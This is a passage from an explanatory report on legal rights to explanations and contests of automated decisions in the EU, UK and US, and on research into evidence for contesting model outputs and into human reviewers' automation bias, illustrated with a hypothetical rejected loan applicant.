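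The ruling's reach depends on how banks use the score. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal. After the judgment, SCHUFA said that most of its customers consider the score important but not usually decisive. Where that is true, an employee weighs the score against other evidence, and Article 22 may cover neither the agency nor the bank.

In February 2025 the Court ruled on what the explanation must contain, in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated the customer a poor credit risk. The Court held that the customer was entitled to learn, in intelligible form, which procedure and principles the company had actually applied to their data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description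 of every step would be enough, but it might be enough to show how far different personal data would have changed the outcome. The Hamburg bank, for example, could tell the cook that she would have scored 56 instead of 44 without the missed payment, which would also let her spot the mistake in her file.

Austrian law had generally let companies withhold information that would reveal a trade secret. The Court ruled out such a blanket exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs, case by case, the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation, so the customer may never see the formula. The GDPR guarantees this kind of explanation only for decisions under Article 22, so an applicant may have no claim to one if an employee really considered the file.

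### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a set of changes to EU digital law that would rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR. The new text would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which companies may make them. The exceptions would stay the same, but a decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could also have made it.

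AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a paper from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes this as a move away from the general ban. That is a fair description of the new wording, but the practical change would probably be smaller, because the Court already treats the article as a ban with exceptions and the Commission kept the exceptions. The new test for contracts matters more. At present a customer can argue that a bank did not need to automate because it could have employed loan officers, but that argument would fail under the Commission's text.

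The proposal then went to the Council, where the governments of the member states negotiate. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reported in March that a first compromise draft had dropped the proposed weakening of Article 22. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed this but still wanted the whole package rejected. By April the Cypriot presidency of the Council had settled on a middle position. According to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note to the delegations, this compromise "preserves the structure of the prohibition with limited exemptions". The compromise kept the Commission's point about contracts in recital 38, a passage of the preamble that guides interpretation. The May draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), opens that recital with the individual's right not to be subject to automated decisions and keeps the point about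 contracts.

The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). SCL, a British society for technology law, does not mention Article 22 in its list of the position's main changes to the GDPR. The spring compromise therefore probably stands, under which the Council drops the Commission's rewrite of the article but keeps the Commission's looser reading of when a contract makes automation necessary. According to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), a report for the German news site netzpolitik.org, governments argued mainly over cookies and the use of personal data to train AI. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position. Rudl expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February, and negotiations with the Council will follow. The 2018 text applies until they finish.

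If the Council's version becomes law, the Hamburg bank will find it easier to justify leaving loan decisions to software, but the cook will still be able to demand human review, give her view and contest the refusal.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to a clear explanation of certain decisions that an organisation makes on the basis of a high-risk AI system's output, even if a human takes part in the decision. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring, recruitment, exam grading and access to public benefits. Article 86 does not give people a right to a human reviewer or require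 the organisation to change the result, and it does not apply where another EU law already provides such an explanation.

Under the Act, a system for a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, which includes not "materially influencing" the outcome of decisions. Examples include systems that perform a narrow procedural task or prepare for a human assessment. The developer decides whether its own system qualifies, but must document and register that judgement. Systems that profile people never qualify, so the exemption could not cover the model that scored the cook.

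National market surveillance authorities, which also police product safety, enforce the Act, and anyone can complain to them. The Act sets maximum fines for breaches of certain duties, but Article 86 is not among them, so each member state decides the penalty for breaching it.

It is unclear whether the right to an explanation in Article 86 already applies. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council gave final approval to an amending law, known as the AI omnibus, on 29 June 2026. The law postponed the rules for the listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. The delay covers the chapter that classifies systems as high-risk and sets the duties of the firms that make and use them. Article 86 is in another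 chapter, which applied from August 2026. A lawyer could therefore argue that the right already exists, but an opponent could reply that no system is legally high-risk yet. The duty to tell people that a high-risk system took part in a decision about them is also postponed, so few people would know to ask for an explanation.

### Rules for gig workers and borrowers

Some newer EU laws give stronger rights, each in a single field. The Platform Work Directive covers people who find work through apps, such as delivery riders and drivers, including the self-employed. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. The directive applies to decisions that an automated system takes or supports, so a platform cannot avoid it by having an employee confirm the system's recommendation.

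A worker can ask for an explanation of any such decision and speak to a contact person who has the training and authority to discuss it. If the platform suspends an account or refuses payment, it must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. The worker can then request a review, and the platform has two weeks to send a substantiated reply. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where it can't, pay compensation. Only a human may decide to suspend or end an account. Data protection authorities enforce these provisions and can impose fines up to the GDPR maximum. But a directive works through national law, so a worker in a country that has missed the deadline for adopting it generally can't rely on it against a private company.

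Borrowers gained similar rights when the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive began to apply on 20 November 2026. If a lender's creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can obtain an explanation, express a view and ask for a review of both the assessment and the decision. Because the assessment only has to "involve" automated processing, the cook in Hamburg has a better claim under this directive than under Article 22. Under the directive, it doesn't matter whether an employee glanced at her score before the bank refused her.

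### The United Kingdom

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened its rules on automated decisions. The Act replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. Companies no longer need a contract, a law or explicit consent for most fully automated decisions. Strict limits remain only for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Companies must always tell people about significant fully automated decisions, let them make representations, provide human intervention on request and allow them to contest the result.

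The Act also defines a decision as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling, and ministers can issue regulations specifying which kinds of involvement count. In its guidance, the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has long asked for active rather than token involvement by someone with the authority and competence to change the outcome. It can fine companies up to £17.5 million or 4% of their worldwide turnover.

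Before the change in British law, a company had to justify making decisions by software alone. Now it can do so by default, and most of the protection depends on people asking for a review after a decision has gone against them. Supporters of the change can point out that applicants have almost the same remedies as before, and that the old list of exceptions stopped few companies.

### The United States

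The United States has no federal counterpart to Article 22, but federal credit law has required lenders to give reasons for rejecting applicants since the 1970s, whether a person or a computer made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that rejects an application must generally notify the applicant within 30 days and either give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, people can dispute an entry in their credit file, and the credit agency usually has 30 days to investigate and must delete or correct what it can't verify.

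If the cook lived in Denver, these old laws would probably solve her problem. The bank would have to name the missed payment, and the agency would have to remove it if it belonged to the previous tenant. The bank would not have to reconsider her application, so she would need to apply again. She could not use either law to object that the model ignores her years in the trade, unless ignoring them amounted to unlawful discrimination.

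California has gone furthest among the states in regulating automated decisions as such. Its privacy agency adopted rules in 2025 under the state's consumer privacy law, and businesses that already use such technology must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules cover significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare, and they apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Technology substantially replaces a human when a business uses its output without human involvement, and the rules set a three-part test for that involvement. The person must

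- know how to interpret and use the output,
- review and analyse the output along with any other relevant information, and
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

If any part is missing, the business must give notice before it uses the technology, explain on request how the technology processed the person's data and what the outcome was, and let people opt out. It need not offer an opt-out if people can appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. Employers can also refuse an opt-out in hiring if the tool works for its purpose and does not discriminate unlawfully, so a rejected applicant may have a right to an explanation but not to human review. Businesses may leave trade secrets out of their explanations, and no authority has to weigh the trade secret claim in each case, whereas the Court of Justice requires this in Europe.

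The agency and the state's attorney general enforce the rules, and individuals cannot sue over violations. The privacy law also exempts personal information covered by federal financial privacy law, so the rules don't apply to much of ordinary bank lending. The rules might therefore help a Californian more when a landlord's screening tool rejects her than when a bank does.

California's legislators have also tried to regulate how employers use automated systems. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broad bill, SB 7, in October 2025. Its successor, SB 947, concerns discipline and dismissal. Under the version introduced in 2026, an employer could not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone, and a person would have to investigate independently before acting on the system's output. This demands more than review, because the investigator has to look for evidence that the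 system did not supply.

Colorado passed the first broad American law on high-risk AI in 2024, postponed it, and then replaced it in 2026 with SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law applies when automated technology "materially influences" a consequential decision, such as one about a job, a loan or a home. Businesses must notify people that they are using the technology. After an adverse decision, the business has 30 days to describe the technology's role in plain language. The person can correct wrong data and request human review and reconsideration, but the business has to provide the review only as far as is commercially reasonable.

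Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and a court order limits even that enforcement. The order arose from a lawsuit that Elon Musk's company xAI filed in April 2026 to block the 2024 law. Coloradans who receive no explanation can't sue under the law themselves, so for now they have little means of enforcing their rights.

### Procedure and grounds for a challenge

Some of these laws give people a procedure for challenging a decision, and some also specify when the challenge should succeed. In their 2021 work on the right to contest AI, the American legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban used this distinction to compare contestation rights. They asked whether a law sets the steps of the procedure in a detailed rule or leaves them to a general standard, and whether it backs the procedure with a substantive right. This gives four types, each of which they illustrated with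 an existing law.

A contestation standard is the loosest type. Article 22 of the GDPR lets the cook contest the decision to refuse her, but it doesn't set a deadline for an answer, describe the hearing or provide a test for deciding whether she is right. A contestation rule sets out the steps but gives little guidance on how to decide the dispute. Under American copyright law, for example, an online platform removes material after a rights holder sends a notice. The uploader can send a counter-notice, and the platform then restores the material after a fixed period unless the rights holder sues.

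The other two types also set criteria for the decision itself. The right to be forgotten, under which Europeans can ask a search engine to remove results about them, is a substantive standard. The search engine must weigh the person's privacy against the public's interest in the information, but has a lot of freedom in how it does this. The Fair Credit Billing Act, which covers disputes over American credit card bills, is a substantive rule. It defines a billing error, gives the customer 60 days to report one and the card company at most 90 days to resolve it, and lets the customer withhold the disputed amount in the meantime.

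Most of the newer laws on AI set broad standards for contesting decisions but create no substantive rights of their own. Britain's Articles 22A to 22D are of this kind, and so is Colorado's right to human review, which is weaker still because it applies only as far as is commercially reasonable. Article 86 of the AI Act is hardly a right to contest, since it provides only for an explanation. The Platform Work Directive comes closest to a substantive rule because it sets a two-week deadline and requires platforms to correct decisions that infringe a worker's rights, although other laws define those rights. The EU's Digital Services Act adds a separate appeal procedure for users whose posts or accounts a platform restricts.

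The distinction helps explain why the law treats the cook's two complaints so differently. Her claim that the missed payment is not hers has a substantive rule behind it, because both the GDPR and American credit law require accurate data. No such rule supports her claim that years in the trade should count as much as years with one employer. A reviewer in Hamburg would have to listen to that claim but could lawfully reject it, because no law settles what a good credit model should value. Legislators could write substantive tests for each field, as they have for card bills, but a billing error is much easier to define than a fair measure of job stability.

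Kaminski and Urban saw merit in a general right to contest, including against private companies. They also noted that American proposals at the time mostly relied on system-wide measures, such as audits and impact assessments, rather than individual rights. Colorado has since moved toward individual rights. Its 2024 law required companies to manage risks and assess impacts themselves, but SB 26-189 mostly replaced these duties with notices and individual requests. This spares businesses a lot of paperwork, but it makes a pattern such as the low scores of seasonal workers less likely to come to light unless many individuals complain.

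### When a human step removes the right

All the general laws on automated decisions apply only when the system played a large enough part in the decision, which gives companies a reason to add a human step. Some of the laws' thresholds are easier to avoid this way than others.

| Law | What the system must have done | What may take a decision outside the law |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Decided alone, or produced a score on which the decision strongly draws | An employee who weighs the score with other evidence |
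| AI Act, Article 86 | Produced a high-risk output on which the decision is based | A successful claim that the system does not materially influence decisions |
| Platform Work Directive | Taken or supported the decision | No human step |
| UK, Articles 22A–22D | Decided without meaningful human involvement | An active reviewer with authority to change the result |
| California's privacy rules | Replaced or substantially replaced a human | A reviewer who passes the three-part test |
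| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Materially influenced the decision | A claim that the output was only a minor factor |

European regulators' joint guidelines on Article 22 of the GDPR warn that a company can't avoid the article by fabricating human involvement, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. Enforcing this requires finding out what the reviewer did. When Uber deactivated the accounts of several drivers for alleged fraud, it maintained that specialists in Kraków had examined the cases. A Dutch court accepted this in 2021, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the human involvement was little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what the employees had considered or what qualified them to judge it. The drivers succeeded because they had a union's backing and a court willing to question the company's account, which few rejected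 loan applicants will have.

California's test is the most precise of these, and an employee who only clicks "confirm" should fail it. It is harder to apply to reviews that fall between that and a thorough one. Suppose a bank has trained its loan officer, given her full authority and shown her each applicant's file, but expects her to review 120 refusals in an eight-hour day, which leaves four minutes for each. She may satisfy all three parts of the test on paper, because it sets no minimum time and doesn't check whether she ever disagrees with the model. The bank would also decide whether she had passed, and an applicant who receives no notice has no reason to suspect that there was anything to dispute.

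The argument for such thresholds is that a person who has really examined the case has already given the applicant what the right would secure. Without a threshold, any business that sorted applications in a spreadsheet might owe every applicant a notice and an appeal. This argument is sound if the examination is as good as the law assumes. When it isn't, an applicant whom software rejects in a second can demand reasons and a fresh review, while an applicant with the same score and the same error on file, whom the officer rejects after four minutes, may get neither.

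Legislators can avoid the problem by making the right depend on a decision's outcome, regardless of how much of the process was automated. American lenders have had to explain refusals on this basis for about fifty years. The EU's revised credit rules come close to this approach by covering any assessment that involves automated processing. The drawback is that more decisions carry a right to an explanation or review, including many that a careful human made.

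## What does a person need to know to show that a decision is wrong?

People with a right to contest a decision still have to say why it is wrong, but the organisation that made it usually holds most of the relevant information. The cook in Hamburg can ask her bank for an explanation, but she may learn how the model works without learning whether it made a mistake about her. The information she needs depends on what counts as a mistake.

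### Three meanings of a correct decision

In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König judge decisions by the decision-maker's own principles. A bank wants to lend to people who will repay, so the normatively correct decision is to approve the cook if she would repay and reject her if she wouldn't. "Normatively correct" here means only that the decision serves the bank's own aim, which someone could still think is bad.

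The bank cannot know in advance whether she will repay, so it can only estimate how likely people with her features are to repay and decide how much risk to accept. If p(x) is the true probability of repayment for people with her features x, and τ is the bank's threshold, the epistemically correct decision is to approve her when p(x) is greater than τ and otherwise to reject her. The cook's bank breaks even at 0.8, so if 85 in every 100 people like her repay, approving her is epistemically correct, even if she later defaults.

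The bank's actual decision is based on a model's estimate of p, the applicant's probability of repayment, and on a file that may contain errors. If the model estimates p at 0.7, the bank rejects her, and the rejection is epistemically incorrect.

Freiesleben and colleagues prefer this approach because most disputes never reach a court. A bank that takes its own standard seriously has a reason to reverse a decision that breaks it, whatever the law says. But the cook cannot use this approach to argue that a threshold of 0.8 is too strict or that banks should lend on other principles. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave such ethical objections aside.

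### What counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors reveal

Several techniques can explain a model's output without anyone having to understand its inner workings. A counterfactual explanation, for example, describes the case most similar to the person's own that would have received the opposite decision. A rejected loan applicant might be told, "You would have got the loan with $3,000 less card debt."

Such an explanation can look like proof of a mistake when it clashes with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree, which sorts cases by asking a series of simple questions, on 1,000 German loan records. They searched for the smallest changes that would have reversed its rejections. One rejected applicant had asked to borrow 1,344, and the model would have approved the same person for 1,382. Most people would expect two nearly identical applications to get the same answer, and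 few would expect asking for more money to help.

If both requests deserve the same answer, either the rejection at 1,344 or the approval at 1,382 is wrong. The clash therefore proves that the model makes an error, but not that the error concerns this applicant. Freiesleben and colleagues call a decision "somewhere contestable" when the model decides wrongly about the person's case or one close to it.

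A person can show that a model treats similar people differently without showing that its decision about them is wrong. In one constructed example, each loan applicant has a single feature x between 0 and 1, which equals their true probability of repayment, and the lender should approve applicants from 0.5 upwards. The model estimates the probability as 2x below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x above it, so it approves people between 0.25 and 0.75. An applicant at 0.2 gets an estimate of 0.4 and is rejected, while an applicant at 0.26 gets an estimate of 0.52 and is approved. The rejected applicant can fairly complain that the model treats similar people differently. But this applicant has only a 20% chance of repaying, so the rejection is right and the error is the approval at 0.26.

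LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) generates many slightly altered versions of the person's case, records the model's estimate for each, and fits a straight-line formula to the results. Each feature's weight in the formula indicates whether raising that feature helps or hurts. For the applicant who had asked for 1,344, loan size had a positive weight, so LIME also indicated that asking for more would help.

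A weight with the wrong sign is weaker evidence of a wrong decision than a strange counterfactual is, because a wrong estimate can still fall on the right side of the threshold. In the constructed example, the model's estimates are far off, and they fall from 0.9 for an applicant at 0.55 to 0.8 for one at 0.6, although the true probability rises with x. LIME would correctly report a negative weight on x near 0.6. Yet the lender should approve everyone from 0.5 to 0.7, and the model does.

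The Anchors technique looks for a short rule that nearly always determines the model's decision, whatever the person's other features are. On the German data, a simpler tree rejected all 83 training applicants who had certain types of bank account and wanted loans longer than 31.5 months. Ten of them had good savings, which a loan officer might consider reason enough to approve a long loan. In the constructed example, the model approves everyone between 0.25 and 0.75, while the correct rule is to reject everyone below 0.5. The two rules conflict between 0.25 and 0.5, which exposes a wrong approval at 0.49 but gives no reason to reverse the approval of an applicant at 0.55.

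This last example works only because the applicant at 0.55 falls outside the correct rule. An applicant who falls under that rule has a stronger case than the argument implies. If good savings were sufficient reason to approve a long loan, the tree wrongly rejected all ten applicants who had them. Those applicants could show this with only the rule and their rejection letters, so the Anchor would add nothing.

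All three results assume that the human intuition is correct, and often it isn't. A lender may rightly treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently, because only one of them can sign a contract. The German example is also weak evidence of how often real lending models behave this strangely. Freiesleben and colleagues let the first tree grow without limit, as an example of a model that fits noise in its data. It was right about 68% of the test applicants, while approving everybody would have been right about 70% of them.

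### Equally good models that disagree

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that they think can justify reversing a decision. The least familiar is predictive multiplicity, which occurs when models that are equally accurate overall give different predictions for the same person. Two developers with the same data can choose different types of model, different settings, or just different random starting values. Their models may make the same number of errors but about different people. Researchers call a collection of such models a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give credible but incompatible accounts of a crime.

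If the bank has no good reason to prefer the model it happened to use, the disagreement sets a minimum for the chance of error. Suppose that the bank trains 100 equally good models, and that 35 would approve the cook and 65 would reject her. One of those decisions is epistemically correct. If it is approval, 65 of the models are wrong about her, and if it is rejection, 35 are. At least 35 are therefore wrong either way:

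chance that a randomly chosen model is wrong about her ≥ min(0.35, 0.65) = 0.35

The bound is the smaller of the two shares, so it ranges from 0, when all the models agree, to 0.5, when they split evenly.

The 35% is a probability over the choice of model, before anyone knows what the chosen model will output. It is not the chance that the bank wrongly rejected her, because the bank has already chosen a model that rejected her. The correct decision about her is fixed, so the rejection is either right or wrong, and the count doesn't show which. A bound of 0 wouldn't guarantee that the rejection was right either. If the bank's past data contain few seasonal workers, all 100 models may reject her and all may be wrong.

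The theorem also assumes that the bank's facts about her are true. All 100 models would use the previous tenant's missed payment, so the figure of 0.35 would mean little until the bank corrected her file.

A split of 35 to 65 therefore seems a good reason to have someone examine the case, but a weak one to reverse the decision without looking further. The bank could fairly reply that most of its models reject the applicant. If it approved everyone whom a third of its models would approve, it would in effect lower its threshold, and some of the extra borrowers would default.

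*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) resolves the disagreement in the individual's favour. It studies RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate inmates' risk of reoffending. Using records of about 17,500 releases, Singh and Castillo built a set of similarly accurate models and proposed giving each inmate the lowest risk any of them assigned. They found that this dealt effectively with the arbitrariness. Under the same policy, the bank would have to approve the cook if even one model in 100 did, which would be hard to defend to its shareholders.

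Singh and Castillo also found that equally accurate models with different weights agreed about individuals considerably more often than in the theoretical worst case. They tested only simple scoring systems, so more complex models may disagree more. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites earlier research in which disagreement was greatest near the threshold and disproportionately affected people from minority groups. A low average rate of disagreement could therefore hide a serious problem for the people most likely to need an appeal.

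Measuring how much models disagree about each person looks practical. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, argue that the Act already requires developers of high-risk systems to report how well they perform for specific people as well as overall. They find that simply retraining the model with different starting values, settings or variations of the data can be enough.

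But they would give the results to the organisation that uses the system, so that it can recognise unreliable outputs. The cook would benefit only if her bank acted on those results. Freiesleben and colleagues want the bank to tell her directly. They also want it to draw the comparison models at random and without regard to her features, so that it can't pick models that agree with its decision.

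### Wrong data and facts the model ignored

An error in the data is much stronger evidence. The cook passes the bank's model once the mistaken missed payment is removed, so the bank must either accept that its original decision was wrong or admit that its model is unreliable. To show this, she needs to see the data the bank used and find out what the model would do with the correct data. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore propose "what-if" access, which would let her try a limited number of alternative inputs.

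Counterfactual explanations are a poor way to find such errors. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote imagine a mortgage applicant, Aisha, whose bank has a wrong figure for her debt relative to her income. A counterfactual would alert her only if it happened to mention that figure. The cook's bank could likewise mention only her card debt. Showing applicants their records and asking them to check would be simpler. The Dun & Bradstreet Austria ruling helps because it entitles people to learn how a company used their data.

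The last kind of evidence is a relevant fact that the model did not use, which Freiesleben and colleagues call overruling evidence. Suppose software flags a student's essay as written by a chatbot, and the student produces handwritten notes and a dated history of drafts. The flag may have been reasonable given the text alone, but it no longer is once the notes and drafts are taken into account.

The argument relies on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle that people should base their beliefs on all the available evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a decision-maker who knew the true probabilities would make no more wrong decisions, on average, with extra facts than without them. Real organisations don't know the true probabilities, and no bank has a model for every fact an applicant might bring. The applicant therefore has to explain why a new fact matters, and the applicant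 and the bank negotiate.

The cook's six years in hotel kitchens are a fact of this kind, but she is in a weaker position than the student. The student's drafts can nearly prove who wrote the essay because it has already been written, whereas nobody can prove that the cook would repay a loan she hasn't received. She can only try to show that people who change employers but stay in one trade repay more often than the model estimates, and the bank owns the records that could show this.

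### Enough to start a review or to reverse a decision

Huang and Grote distinguish two standards of evidence that the word "contest" tends to conflate. A triggering standard requires that the person have enough information to start a review, while an overturning standard requires enough to reverse the decision. Huang and Grote adopt the triggering standard. What counts as enough under either standard depends on the law or practice in the field.

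The distinction weakens the case against counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors. The applicant who would have succeeded by asking for 38 more cannot show that the model was wrong to reject the smaller request, but should easily get a review. The bank then has to work out which of the two decisions is wrong, and it has the model and the data to do so. The 35 to 65 split also seems enough for a review, while a correction that lifts the cook's score above 50 should be enough for a reversal.

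Counterfactuals are most useful for exposing discrimination. If a rejected job applicant learns that the model would have offered an interview to an otherwise identical white applicant, Huang and Grote think this alone may be sufficient grounds to demand that the employer revoke the decision. More often, a counterfactual is only part of a case. Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, was rejected for low-skilled jobs because of a personality test. To contest the result, he needed to know the counterfactual that a better test score would have got him an interview. He also had to show that his illness had lowered his score and that it didn't affect how well he did the job, and neither of these facts is a counterfactual.

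The person also needs the right counterfactual out of many possible ones. Advice on recourse covers things people can change, such as debt, while evidence of discrimination usually concerns things they can't, such as race or age. A model might reject a woman who isn't white and accept her only if both her race and her sex were different, so changing either one alone wouldn't reveal the problem. With n attributes that each have two values, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations of changes to check, which is 3 for two attributes and 31 for five. If the employer chooses which counterfactuals to disclose, it can leave out those that show discrimination.

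Huang and Grote would let people put several questions of their own to the model, with help from a case worker who knows the law, the statistics and the field. They imagine a vegan called Yaojun, whom a hospital's model classifies as at high risk of chronic fatigue. Vegans often get too little iron, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, which tends to cause too much. He knows his diagnosis but may not realise that it is relevant to the prediction, just as patients often don't know which of their habits a doctor needs to hear about. The proposal has not been tested, but it addresses a problem that better explanations alone would not solve.

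### Reasons for the system as a whole

Even with a case worker, the person takes the system's purpose for granted. *Beyond Transparency* (Pamuk, 2025) argues that when governments use AI, individual explanations can leave people more dependent on those in power. Pamuk imagines a child protection system that tells parents what they must change to keep their child, such as stopping drinking, getting mental health treatment or moving house. Parents would have little choice but to comply, even if they couldn't see why the advice made sense or why the system had selected it. The advice would give them a way to keep their child, but it would also give the state more power over how they live.

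Social workers also set conditions for parents, but Pamuk points out that parents can argue with a social worker. Her objection is strongest against counterfactuals used as recourse, and much weaker when someone like the cook uses a counterfactual to expose an error.

Pamuk is also sceptical of publishing technical details about how a system works. Techniques such as LIME approximate a complicated model with a simpler one, and somebody has to decide which parts to represent closely. Most citizens can't interpret the results, and officials often can't either, so both depend on experts, who frequently work for the companies that built the systems.

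Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, was unusually open about the tool it uses to help decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. It published much of its data and commissioned outside evaluations. Researchers still disagree about whether the tool is biased against Black or poor families, and Pamuk notes that county officials never justified their choices in a public forum that would reach the families most affected.

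She proposes instead that the officials responsible justify the system as a whole. They would explain in ordinary language why they set it up, what they told it to predict, which errors they were prepared to accept, and which groups gain and lose, appealing to political values such as fairness. Not everyone has to accept their reasons, but the public must be able to question them and impose consequences through hearings, legislatures, the press or protest.

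Her example is the algorithm that set British pupils' A-level grades in 2020, when the government cancelled the exams because of Covid-19. The algorithm used each school's past results and each pupil's rank within the school. Almost 40% of pupils received lower grades than they expected, and good pupils at large state schools did worst. Such a pupil might have learned from a counterfactual to aim for a higher rank. The government's own account revealed much more, because it linked the results to a decision to limit grade inflation and keep to past averages. Protests followed, and the head of the exams regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant resigned.

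Pamuk observes that the algorithm broke no law and would have met Lazar's procedural standards. This is slightly unfair to Lazar, who also requires good ends, but she is right that a legal check would have missed what angered people. The case also suits her argument unusually well, because pupils all over the country got their results at the same time and could each compare their grade with the one they had expected, so individual information helped to reveal the pattern. Rejected borrowers don't know each other and have no expected score to compare.

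Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025), in *Two Means to an End Goal*, similarly conclude that descriptions of how an AI system works don't support a challenge on their own. They interviewed 14 experts on AI regulation and design, who sorted cards naming ways to explain or contest decisions and discussed an algorithm that the French welfare agency uses to detect fraud. The paper distinguishes descriptive explanations, of how a system works, from normative ones, which give the reasons for its decisions and its use. One expert said that a description doesn't justify that "the decision is correct, accurate, and legit".

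This was the judgement of 14 experts, not a study of people who had tried to challenge a decision, and it seems too sweeping. When everyone accepts the standard, a description is enough to show that a decision is wrong. If the bank counts someone else's missed payment against the cook, she can object without a theory of fair lending. She needs normative reasons when the standard itself is in dispute, as it is over seasonal work. If a regulator made the bank explain why it counts years with one employer, and publish how often seasonal workers repay, she would have evidence that no explanation of her own score could provide.

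A well-justified system can still make the wrong decision about an individual. Suárez Ferreira, Slavkovik and Casillas (2025), in *Am I Being Treated Fairly?*, argue that people have a right to find out whether a system treated them fairly and to use what they learn to seek redress. They point out that developers design most fairness tests for their own use, and that a system can pass a test for groups and still treat one person unfairly. They concede that non-experts may struggle even with simplified information, and their plan includes independent mediators.

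### Trade secrets, gaming and cost

Companies object that providing all this would reveal trade secrets. The objection is strongest against what-if access. The cook's bank uses a starting score and four weights, so five well-chosen queries that returned exact scores would reveal the whole model. If the bank answered only yes or no, or limited the number of queries, it would reveal much less. A real model with hundreds of features would also be harder to copy, although competitors could pool their answers. The other evidence is less sensitive, since the cook's own file is hardly a trade secret and telling her that 35 of 100 models would approve her doesn't reveal their weights.

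Gaming is a danger when people can change a feature without changing what it is meant to measure. Huang and Grote add that better-off applicants are more able to do this, so explanations could widen inequality. But having a false entry deleted is not gaming, and an applicant who learns that race affected the outcome can't change their race. The risk is greater when people supply new facts from outside the model, because someone has to check them. One expert interviewed by Schmude and colleagues thought that poorly justified decisions encourage people to adapt their behaviour to whatever they believe the algorithm rewards. If so, better reasons might reduce gaming, but there is not enough evidence in the interviews to establish that.

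Cost is the most serious objection. Another expert predicted that institutions that explained themselves properly would be "submerged by requests and contestation". But some forms of support cost far more than others. The bank has to train and check its 100 models only once for all its applicants, whereas providing case workers and considering new evidence takes staff time in every dispute. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that an organisation that can't afford to support challenges should perhaps not automate the decision.

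That reply is not entirely convincing, because going back to human decisions wouldn't give the cook this evidence either. Loan officers also disagree with each other, and nobody tells applicants how many of them would have said yes. Critics of a right to explanation see a double standard here, and some would prefer independent bodies to test models before use, as they do with medicines. Huang and Grote answer that relying on such tests would leave individuals with no part in the process. A more practical defence of the stricter standard for models is that a bank can run the cook's file through 100 of them in seconds, whereas having 100 loan officers read it would be expensive.

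## Do human reviewers catch the system's errors?

Even an applicant with good evidence depends on the person who reviews it. Most laws on automated decisions treat that person as a safeguard, on the assumption that a reviewer with the right authority and competence will notice mistakes. Experiments give reasons to doubt this, but they also show what helps reviewers notice mistakes.

### Checking an output and reconsidering a decision

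A loan officer may check the model's output before the bank acts on it, or reconsider a refusal after the applicant complains.

Suppose a reviewer checks 120 refusals a day and one in 20 is wrong. She then has to find six mistakes among 114 correct refusals, with nothing to distinguish them. She usually works from the same file the model used. Nothing in the cook's file shows that the missed payment belongs to a previous tenant, so she could be fully alert and still confirm the refusal.

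An officer who handles complaints has a single case, a stated reason to doubt the decision, and often a document the model never used. If she fails to correct an error, it is more likely because the bank has already committed itself, so siding with the applicant means telling colleagues they were wrong. The hearing officers Citron describes were in this position and tended to presume the computer was right. A complaints officer also hears only from people who noticed a mistake and had the energy to dispute it.

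Researchers have mostly studied people who check outputs. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes work on oversight as largely controlled studies of artificial tasks and conceptual arguments, with little about what overseers do at work. The experiments therefore tell us more about an officer checking 120 files than about one handling a complaint.

### Why reviewers accept wrong outputs

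The best-known reason is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss problems the machine did not flag. For example, if the bank's officers open only files with scores between 40 and 50, they will never see an applicant whose score two false entries have lowered to 35.

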